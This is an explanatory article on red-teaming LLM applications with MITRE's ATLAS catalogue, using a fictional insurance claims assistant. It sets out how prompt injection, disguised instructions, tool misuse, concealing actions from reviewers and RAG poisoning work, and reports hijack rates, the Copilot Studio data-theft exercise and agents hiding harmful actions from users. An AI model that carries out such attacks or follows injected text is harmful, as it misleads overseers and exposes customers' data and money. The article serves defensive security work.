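# Red-Team Exercises for Generative AI Built from Adversary Techniques: Prompt Manipulation, Retrieval Interference and Inference Probing

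## What is being attacked, and what does a matrix of adversary techniques contain?

A red-team exercise is an authorised attack on an organisation's own systems. Testers act as an adversary and try to reach something an attacker would want, so that the organisation can repair the weakness before a real attacker finds it. The practice began in military war games and is routine in computer security. Companies now apply it to generative AI, particularly to products that run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text.

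The main public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, which the American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. A team that works from ATLAS picks techniques, combines them into a plausible attack and runs it against a whole LLM application, which includes the model and its instructions, data sources, tools, interface and permissions. How much harm an attacker can do depends heavily on the parts around the model.

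### One request through a claims assistant

A fictional insurer's claims department uses an AI assistant that reads customers' email, searches a policy wiki and past claim files, drafts replies, and proposes payments for a supervisor to approve. A customer writes that a pipe has burst in her kitchen and attaches a plumber's invoice. A claims handler opens the case and types a request for an assessment and a draft reply.

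The software around the model now assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer. The system prompt goes in first and holds the developers' standing instructions to cite the policy clause, never promise money in a reply and propose payments only on open claims. Only the insurer's developers can change the system prompt, but it doesn't grant or refuse permissions. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) treats system prompts as guidelines for the model and advises developers to pair them with separate checks on inputs, outputs and tool use.

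The user message follows the system prompt, and here it is the handler's typed request. She has signed in, so the application can look up who she is and what she may see. The software then adds the customer's email and the text of the invoice. Anyone who knows the claims department's email address can write this part of the context without an account. The model receives the developers' rules, the handler's request and the email as one run of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from material to work on, which makes prompt injection possible.

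The assistant also needs facts that neither the handler nor the customer has supplied. The application finds them through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document store and adds the best matches to the context before the model answers. The store includes a wiki that everyone in the claims department can edit. It also includes past claims, which contain old customer emails and repair estimates as well as handlers' notes, so outsiders wrote a good part of them. The search runs under a service account (an account that belongs to software) that can open every claim the insurer has ever handled, but the handler can open only claims from her own region. Unless the application checks her access rights for each passage, the assistant will show her files that she can't open in the claims system. MITRE warns of this gap for agents, which are LLM applications that can act through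 tools, and advises that an agent acting for one person should have no permission that the person lacks.

The model can only request a payment, by producing a short structured message with a tool name, a claim number, an amount and a bank account. Ordinary program code carries out the request, here by adding an entry to the payment queue, again with the service account's rights. Anyone who has placed text in the context could have influenced the amount and the account number. A supervisor then approves or rejects the entry under her own authority. She can compare the proposed payment with the invoice if her screen shows both, but if it shows only the assistant's summary, she can check the payment only against text the model wrote.

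The draft reply appears in the handler's browser with its formatting, links and images. The browser loads images automatically, and the address of an image on an outside server can contain data, so displaying the reply can send information out of the company. MITRE lists this technique as LLM Response Rendering. When the handler presses send, the reply goes out in the insurer's name.

Last, the application logs the context, the tool call and the answer. Only the application should be able to add to this log. Security staff and developers can read it, so they can also see customers' data. For agents, MITRE recommends logging the intermediate steps, data access, tool use and the agent's identity as well as the inputs and outputs. Once the handler closes the claim, the customer's email joins the past claims, and a search can bring it into a colleague's context months later.

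An outsider could put text in front of the model by sending an email, without breaking into the insurer's network. From then on, the permissions that mattered were those of the service account, the handler and the supervisor.

### How the matrix works

Red teaming such a system means testing all of it. In July 2026 MITRE added an entry on AI red teams to ATLAS's list of defensive measures. It describes recurring, authorised exercises that simulate realistic adversaries and cover retrieval systems, identities and permissions, user interfaces and human workflows as well as the model. By that description, the exercise would include the supervisor's approval screen. Model-behaviour testing is much narrower because the tester sends prompts and judges only the text that comes back.

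ATLAS supplies the attacker behaviour, arranged as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, which is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. The sixteen tactics are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, AI Model Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, AI Attack Staging, Command and Control, Exfiltration, and Impact. An attacker may skip some of them or follow a different order. Against the claims assistant, Reconnaissance might mean reading the insurer's job adverts to learn which model it uses. The email would provide Initial Access, and a payment on a false claim would be the Impact.

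The columns hold techniques, the methods of reaching a tactic's goal, and one technique can serve several goals. A jailbreak, for instance, is a prompt or a change to the model that makes it produce what its safety training withholds. MITRE connects jailbreaks with Defense Evasion, because they get past guardrails, but also with Privilege Escalation, because a jailbroken model may call tools for the attacker's purposes. Some techniques divide further into sub-techniques, which carry an extra number at the end of the identifier. The entry for prompt injection in the July 2026 data, in paraphrase, looks like this:

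| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection |
| Description | An attacker writes input that makes an LLM behave in ways its developers did not intend, often by displacing part of its original instructions. The injection can give the attacker a first foothold, get past the model's defences or issue privileged commands, and its effects can last for a whole session. |
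| Sub-technique AML.T0051.000 | Direct: the attacker is the user and types the prompt. Maturity: Realized |
| Sub-technique AML.T0051.001 | Indirect: the prompt arrives in data that the LLM takes in from elsewhere, such as a website or database. Maturity: Demonstrated |
| Sub-technique AML.T0051.002 | Triggered: a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets the prompt off. Maturity: Demonstrated |
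| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Counterpart in ATT&CK | None |
| Created; last modified | 25 October 2023; 27 May 2026 |

The entry contains neither the wording of an attack nor its success rate, so a team has to write the attack for its own system and measure the rate itself.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence for the maturity label, which dates from September 2025. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The label doesn't show how often an attack succeeds or how much damage it does. No sub-technique has a higher label than its parent, but many have a lower one, so a team that reads only the parent's label can overrate the evidence for a particular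 sub-technique.

Of the 101 techniques in the July 2026 ATLAS data, 45 are Realized (used in real attacks), 51 are Demonstrated and 5 are Feasible. MITRE tags each technique for predictive AI (systems that classify or detect), generative AI, agentic AI, or enterprise (ordinary company computing). Thirty-two techniques, including phishing and the abuse of existing accounts, have only the enterprise tag. Another 34 have only the generative or agentic tags, and of these, 7 are Realized, 25 Demonstrated and 2 Feasible. So for attacks specific to language models and agents, the evidence in ATLAS comes mostly from red teams and demonstrations.

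The tags are less useful for narrowing the list. The claims assistant is generative and agentic and runs on ordinary company systems, so the tags rule out only three of the 101 techniques, those tagged just as predictive.

The catalogue also contains case studies, which describe particular attacks, each with an actor, a target and a date. MITRE classes each one as an exercise or an incident. In an early exercise from 2020, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks trained a model similar to their own detector of malware traffic, using a public paper as a guide, and then adjusted samples until the model failed to detect them. In an early incident, an unknown actor uploaded altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a virus-sharing service. Some of the copies could not run, but classifiers still assigned them to the same ransomware family.

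The July data lists 37 mitigations, or defensive measures. Several apply directly to the claims assistant, such as human approval of an agent's actions and limits on tool use once untrusted data has entered the context.

### From malware detectors to agents

The Palo Alto Networks and VirusTotal cases both concern classifiers, and both date from the year MITRE and Microsoft, with other contributors, launched the first version of the framework. MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). It took 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems.

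An update in November 2023, again made with Microsoft, added techniques for attacking language models to the matrix. MITRE (2023) tied the new techniques to cases that users and security researchers had found that year. In one, a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation history. In another, a demonstration called PoisonGPT, its creators altered a pre-trained model so that it returned false facts, then uploaded it to the largest public hub for models. The third concerned MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions. Prompt injection gave access to the host system's environment variables and the application's GPT-3 key, which an attacker could have used to run up charges on the application's account. Testers who checked only the quality of the model's answers would have had no reason to look for that key.

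Entries on poisoned retrieval followed in March 2025. In September 2025, MITRE added a large group on agents, developed with the security company Zenity, which included poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to send data out. The data then held 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. By July 2026 it held 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits part of the expansion to a research project with sixteen organisations, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases.

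ATLAS grew by half in ten months, but some of that growth came from dividing existing techniques more finely rather than from new attacks. On 31 July 2026, for example, MITRE split the poisoning of agent tools into three sub-techniques, according to whether the malicious part is in the tool's description, its code or its responses. These counts go out of date quickly, so a team that reports its coverage of ATLAS needs to give the version.

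ATT&CK is still the framework most similar to ATLAS. According to *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the security company CrowdStrike, ATLAS covers attacks on data pipelines, models and their behaviour in use, while ATT&CK covers attacks on operating systems and networks. The two share the same structure, and all but two of ATLAS's 16 tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, still have a counterpart in ATT&CK.

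The division of labour has also become less clear, because a red team can now find much the same behaviour under two identifiers. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added what MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes as AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article for a Japanese security news site, reports that these include prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents.

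The Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is a short list of risks for people who build and secure such applications. The tenth entry in the 2025 edition is Unbounded Consumption, the risk that use of the model runs out of control. A developer can use this entry as a heading in a risk review. MITRE's ATLAS covers the same problem by describing the attacker's methods. Its entry on Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) gives a tester three to try: floods of cheap queries, small numbers of expensive ones, and instructions that send an agent into needless tool calls.

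### Where the three attack families sit

CrowdStrike's guide, in its step on red-team scenarios, suggests that exercises for generative AI can include "prompt manipulation, retrieval context interference, or inference probing". CrowdStrike offers these as examples and attaches no technique identifiers to them. The grouping is a practitioner's shorthand, and ATLAS has no categories with these names.

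The terms are still easy to match to entries. Prompt manipulation covers input worded to make the model depart from its instructions or safety training. Retrieval interference means changing what the search brings into the context, for instance by planting a page in the insurer's wiki. Inference probing means querying the deployed model or application to learn what it was not meant to reveal. The table gives the main entries for each, with their labels from the July 2026 data.

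| Family | Technique | Identifier | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | LLM Prompt Injection | AML.T0051 | Realized |
| | – Direct | AML.T0051.000 | Realized |
| | – Indirect | AML.T0051.001 | Demonstrated |
| | – Triggered | AML.T0051.002 | Demonstrated |
| | LLM Jailbreak | AML.T0054 | Realized |
| | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | AML.T0068 | Demonstrated |
| Retrieval interference | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | AML.T0064 | Demonstrated |
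| | Retrieval Content Crafting | AML.T0066 | Demonstrated |
| | RAG Poisoning | AML.T0070 | Demonstrated |
| | False RAG Entry Injection | AML.T0071 | Demonstrated |
| | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | AML.T0099 | Feasible |
| Inference probing | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | AML.T0024 | Realized |
| | – Infer Training Data Membership | AML.T0024.000 | Feasible |
| | – Invert AI Model | AML.T0024.001 | Feasible |
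| | – Extract AI Model | AML.T0024.002 | Realized |
| | Extract LLM System Prompt | AML.T0056 | Feasible |
| | LLM Data Leakage | AML.T0057 | Demonstrated |
| | Discover LLM System Information | AML.T0069 | Demonstrated |
| | – System Prompt | AML.T0069.002 | Demonstrated |

None of the retrieval entries is Realized. Red teams have made most of these attacks work on realistic systems, but MITRE does not attribute any of them to a real attacker. Under inference probing, the Realized label on AML.T0024 applies to model extraction, in which the attacker trains a copy on the target's answers. Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, is only Feasible. The labels on this three-step scale are also somewhat inconsistent. Extracting a system prompt is Feasible under AML.T0056, while discovering one is Demonstrated under AML.T0069.002, although the two entries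 describe nearly the same act.

The families also overlap. An attacker who plants a wiki page with hidden instructions for the claims assistant is using RAG poisoning, and the attack becomes indirect prompt injection when the model reads the page. Much of ATLAS falls outside all three families. Suppose the insurer installs an email tool from an outside supplier, and the tool's code adds a hidden recipient to every reply. MITRE classifies this as AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110, Realized). The attacker needs no crafted prompt, poisoned document or queries to the model, so an exercise limited to the three families would miss this attack.

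## How does prompt manipulation work?

Prompt manipulation works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is asked to process in the same form. The claims assistant's software converts the whole context, from the system prompt to the plumber's invoice, into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model uses all these tokens in the same calculation to work out which token is likely to come next, so a sentence in the invoice can affect the result just as a sentence in the system prompt can.

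### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases used to have a similar weakness. Suppose the insurer's website has a box for a customer's surname, and the program behind it inserts the visitor's text directly into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command in the box can then change what the whole command does, and perhaps read or delete the entire customer table.

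Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the command first, then uses the surname only as a value to search for. If a visitor types a command fragment, the database searches for a customer with that text as their surname. This separation always holds because the database's code enforces it.

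Language models have no such slot. Applications do mark where each part of the context begins and ends, often with special tokens that a user cannot type, and models learn during training to treat the parts differently. But the markers are inputs to the same calculation as everything else, so they reduce the chance that the model acts on an order in an email without ruling it out. Attackers can also imitate the markers. In MITRE's sub-technique Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000), an attacker finds out which delimiters an application puts around retrieved text and later uses them to confuse the model.

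Telling the model which text is only data does not always prevent manipulation either. The security company Reco planted a fake internal routing note in a sales record that an agent would read. The agent ran on Anthropic's Fable model, and its system prompt told it to treat record fields as passive data and never follow instructions inside them. When a user asked for a follow-up message to a sales lead, the agent first looked up another company's deals, as the planted note directed.

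A strict separation would also make the assistant less useful. The handler wants it to notice that the customer is asking for an answer by Friday, so the model has to interpret the requests in the email. It has to learn the difference between understanding a request and carrying it out, and it usually gets this right, but not always.

### Injection and jailbreak

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. They differ in who writes the text, who suffers and which rule the attack breaks.

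| | Who writes the text | Who usually suffers | Which rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The organisation that runs the application, or people whose data it holds | The developer's instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider whose content the application reads | The user and the organisation | The rule that only the developer and the user give orders |
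| Jailbreak | Usually the user | People outside the conversation, if someone acts on the output | The model maker's safety rules |

A claims handler makes a direct injection if she words her request so that the assistant proposes a payment on a closed claim, because the insurer's system prompt forbids such payments. A fraudster makes an indirect injection by hiding text in an invoice to redirect the money. A handler who gets the assistant to write working malware has jailbroken it, even if the insurer's developers never mentioned malware.

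MITRE lists common ways to word a jailbreak, including role play, a fictional frame, an encoded or translated request, and a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates. Software can also search for jailbreak prompts automatically. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can retrain the model to stop refusing and doesn't need a jailbreak prompt. MITRE's categories of direct injection and jailbreak overlap, because its entry for direct injection includes getting a model to generate harmful content, which is also the usual aim of a jailbreak.

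Tests for jailbreaks and prompt injections measure success differently. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and used a panel of five other models to check each apparent success. A test like this measures whether the model produced something it should have withheld. Injection tests often check for an action that would be innocent in other circumstances, such as marking an email as read, which a model has no general reason to refuse. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a marketing email leads an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

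A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still be easy to hijack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections against agents, no model refused in more than 1.0% of runs. A judge model rated an average of 19.6% of each model's undefended attack runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check gave 15.4%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) recommends testing with harmless instructions because a model may fall for an injection but still decline to act when the requested act is plainly harmful. A test made up only of harmful acts would wrongly count that model as resistant to injection.

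### The attack in ATLAS's terms

Suppose a fraudster wants the insurer to pay a false claim into his account. His first step is LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065, Realized). He uses what he knows about the application to write a prompt, then revises it until it works consistently.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest that gives some idea of which wordings work. They sorted the contestants' attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy overall, which worked in 4.3% of 13,878 submissions, was to imitate the model's own reasoning so that the decision to act seems already made. Instructions to suspend critical or safety-related thinking succeeded 4.1% of the time, and promises of reward or threats of punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time. These differences are small and could have come from a few contestants submitting the same approach repeatedly.

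The fraudster then has to get the prompt to the model, which is the injection itself (AML.T0051). He has no account with the insurer, so he uses the indirect route and attaches an invoice to an email. If the assistant starts work automatically when an email arrives, MITRE's "triggered" sub-technique applies too. He could also leave the prompt in a document that the assistant will find in a later search, which is a form of retrieval interference.

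People may also read the invoice, so he disguises the text. LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068, Demonstrated) covers tiny type, letters in the background colour, hidden web-page elements, and instructions inside an image's pixels or a file's metadata. It also covers encoded text, which may get past both an automatic filter and a human reader. The software still extracts the disguised text for the model, even though the claims handler sees an ordinary invoice.

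So far the fraudster has changed only what the model writes. AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053, Demonstrated) lets the fraudster affect the insurer's systems too, because ordinary code carries out the model's tool calls with the service account's rights. This may give the attacker access to tools that no user can operate directly. In December 2025, Tenable, another security company, published a simple example in which its researchers used an injected prompt to make a travel-booking agent call its update tool and change a price from $1,000 to $0. MITRE's entry also includes links that open another installed application and make it do something, even though the developer never gave the agent that application as a tool. These links may bypass the usual request for the user's confirmation.

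The last step, LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067, Demonstrated), keeps people from noticing the attack. The attacker's prompt shapes the parts of an answer that readers rely on, such as its tone, links, suggested next steps, document details and citations. A citation can be invented, wrong, or correct but attached to material that the attacker supplied. At the insurer, the injected text might make the assistant describe the payment as routine and cite the proper policy clause, so the supervisor who approves payments would see a reassuring summary.

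In 32 of their 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. The requirement to conceal the action lowers the published success rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply, which gives the headline rate of 8.5%.

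### The Copilot Studio exercise

Zenity, which helped MITRE write the agent techniques, published an exercise that covers most of these steps. ATLAS records it as case study AML.CS0037. The target was a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents without programming. Zenity's researchers built the agent as a simplified replica of one that the consulting firm McKinsey had made and Microsoft had showcased. They connected it to a file of account owners and to Salesforce, a system for customer records. The agent read a support inbox and acted on whatever arrived.

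*A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the discovery stage. According to PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, the attacker first searches the organisation's website for support addresses that an agent might be handling. He emails them and checks the automatic replies for signs of AI. Then he sends a prompt asking the agent to write to a different address of his choosing. If a message arrives there, he knows that an agent is reading the inbox and that it follows instructions from strangers.

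After that, the researchers could question the agent by email. They varied the prompt to learn what the agent could access, and it revealed the name of its knowledge file, "Customer Support Account Owners.csv", and the Salesforce tool that fetches records. Four of the record's 14 steps fall under the Discovery tactic, more than under any other. The researchers took little of value in these steps, but their next prompt depended on the exact names.

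Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes the theft, which took two emails. The first told the agent to reply with the contents of the named file, and the agent sent back the whole file within seconds. The replica's file had only about ten rows, though Zenity puts the limit at roughly a hundred rows per message. The second email told the agent to fetch customer records with the Salesforce tool and send them to the attacker. The agent retrieved all the records and sent dozens of them, as many as would fit, in one email. No employee clicked on or approved anything.

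The exercise shows that the platform allowed this attack on an agent of this design. Zenity did not attack McKinsey's own agent, so the exercise doesn't show that anyone took data from McKinsey. Zenity sells security for agents and has a commercial interest in alarming results, but Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2025, after Zenity reported it on 21 February. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty of $8,000.

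The fix stopped Zenity's prompts from working. Zenity inferred from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise injections and keep them from the agent. Zenity expected other wordings to get through, since an attacker can vary the phrasing, topic and language almost without limit. Microsoft had to patch Copilot Studio again in January 2026. Claw Times (2026) reports that Capsule Security had found another injection flaw, this time through forms on Microsoft's SharePoint, and that the patch did not fully prevent data theft.

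Other repairs would not depend on recognising the attack. The agent's owner could accept email only from known addresses, as Zenity advises. The owner could also limit where the agent may send mail, or let the Salesforce tool return only the record of the customer who wrote in. With any of these limits, the same prompt could still mislead the model, but the customer database would be much harder to steal.

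### How often current models are hijacked

A hijack rate depends on how skilled the attacker is, how many tries the tester allows and which safeguards are running. The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests before it released the model in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new one. The browser test used attacks that had worked against the older Opus 4.7. The safeguards in the right-hand column are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

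| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success with injection safeguards off | Success with them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%; 38 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 scenarios |
| Computer use through a graphical interface | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios |
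| Web browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%; 10 scenarios | 0%; none |

Both coding rows use the same model and scenarios, so the rise from 9% to 57% comes from the better attacker. Anthropic considers the stronger test much more permissive than real conditions because the attacker practised on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each. Safeguards cut the rate by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

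Many of the successful attacks were against an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that look for hacking misuse, and when one of them flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the stronger coding test this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The safeguard against hacking misuse therefore made prompt injection more likely to succeed, and a customer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would often have been relying on a different model.

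Earlier cards make the trend hard to read. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 that attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try. By the 200th try, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic probably used the same 14 scenarios in September, when the attacker succeeded in only 2, which looks like progress. But in coding, the attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts, while the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, a later model, with the probes off. The February attacks on coding probably failed largely because the attacker was weaker.

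A fixed set of attacks has a similar problem. Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of attacks from its public contests. On the version in Anthropic's September card, an attacker got past Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen, with injection-specific protections off but the general misuse classifiers on. The same card lists 4.8% for Opus 5 after fifteen attempts, while The Decoder reported 2.0% when the model came out. Between the two reports, the reported benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the results began to include answers from fallback models.

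OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the August figures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it built for red teaming. Indirect attacks on agents succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models. The direct and indirect rates are averages over different tests, so the difference between them may not come entirely from the route of the attack. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than Sol.

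The figures for Google's Gemini models come from outside tests. In benchmark results published by Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public interfaces, which may have had extra safeguards. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* attacked four versions of Gemini with the protections outside the model switched off. It used groups of AI agents that write and improve injections together, and more capable models did this better. If that holds generally, the progress that makes models more robust will also help attackers.

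In a contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran with partners including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (12,000 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (19,600 attempts). Most models ran with extended reasoning turned off. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would first have to find out. But they had only one turn, so they could not adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation.

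Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but contestants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of attackers running out of ideas, so an attacker who can send many emails has more chances to succeed.

Judging by the contest results, a red team that tests a strong model with prompts collected from weak ones will probably overestimate the strong model's security. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

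Small models remain far easier to hijack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) put injections into synthetic documents that models had to use to produce compliance records. The average success rate was above 83% for three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and 10.7% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's rate varied widely by type of injection. Attempts to override its instructions never worked and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time, so other kinds of injection must have succeeded far more often than 10.7% of the time.

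Gray Swan has continued the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bounty for injections against agents in commercial use. The bounty should better show how well whole products resist injections, since the organisers built the contest environments themselves.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to give less weight to some parts of the context, though they can't give it a database-style slot. The usual ranking puts the model maker's rules first, then the developer's system prompt, then the user's message. Tool results and retrieved documents come last and should carry no authority of their own. Dziemian and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues (2024) among the training methods meant to make models more robust in this way.

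The training uses two kinds of examples and makes the right response to each more likely. In the first kind, the lower-ranked text contains a request compatible with the higher-ranked instructions, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish, and the model should comply. In the second kind, the two conflict. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's files, and the model should ignore it and finish the user's task. Without examples of the first kind, a model could learn to ignore its users.

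There is decent evidence that some kind of training helps. In the contest, a model's resistance was only weakly related to its general ability, as measured by a test of scientific knowledge, and the relation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had nearly the same score on that test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than ability. These results don't isolate the effect of ranking, since developers combine it with other safety training and seldom publish the details.

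Contestants also broke Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model built to resist prompt injection. Successful attacks on it began to accumulate faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and others reused it.

Several of the best attacks worked by making low-ranked text look high-ranked. This is possible because the model has to judge where text came from in order to rank it, and the attacker writes some of the evidence it uses. When Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models, fake delimiters and fake user or assistant messages were among the three strategies that transferred best, with success rates around 30%. The most widely effective template presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, so the planted text seemed to come from whoever ran the system. With minor changes, it worked in 21 of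 the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers should also limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering its choice of actions.

Ranking instructions also doesn't help when the harmful text contains no instruction. A handler may legitimately ask the assistant to pay the plumber using the details on the invoice. If a fraudster has changed the account number, the assistant can follow every instruction in the right order of priority and still propose a payment to the fraudster.

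## How can an attacker interfere with what the application retrieves?

An attacker can also change an application's answers by changing the documents it searches. A false account number in the insurer's wiki can mislead the claims assistant just as one on an invoice can. But planted text has no effect until a search brings it into the context, so it first has to outrank genuine documents.

### How a search chooses passages

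The application prepares its document store in advance. It splits each document into chunks of a few sentences or paragraphs, so that a search can return only the relevant part. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. The model has learned to give related texts similar vectors, so a question about a burst pipe can match a page on water damage even if the two share few words.

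When the handler asks a question, the application turns it into a vector too. It then compares this vector, q, with the vector p of each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in p and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems use the dot product alone, which also favours chunks with longer vectors.

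The application adds the k chunks with the highest scores to the context, and k is often about five. In many systems, the search returns a longer list, and a second model, called a reranker, reads each chunk alongside the question and picks the best few.

Suppose the handler asks for the bank account of a firm called Brookside Plumbing, and k is 3. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The question's vector is (4, 3), with length 5. An attacker who has taken over an employee's account adds a wiki page about Brookside's bank details. The page's vector is (15, 8), with length 17. The dot product is 4 × 15 + 3 × 8 = 84, so the similarity is 84 / (5 × 17) = 0.988.

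| Chunk | Vector | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted wiki page with a false account number | (15, 8) | 0.988 | – | 1 |
| Old repair estimate from Brookside, without bank details | (12, 5) | 0.969 | 1 | 2 |
| Wiki page on how to pay repairers | (3, 4) | 0.960 | 2 | 3 |
| Supplier list with the bank details of forty firms | (24, 7) | 0.936 | 3 | 4 (left out) |

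The supplier list contains the right account number, but it covers forty firms, so a page written for a question about one firm matches that question more closely. Once the list drops to fourth place, the false number is the only one in the model's context.

### The PoisonedRAG experiments

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks in the top k for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading the text. The two can conflict, because a copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer.

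The attacker builds each text from two parts. If the attacker can't inspect the search model, the first part is the question itself, since no other text is more similar to it. The second part is a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. The attacker tests this passage by giving it to a model as the only context, and generates another if the model doesn't produce the false answer. Getting a passage that worked took fewer than three tries on average.

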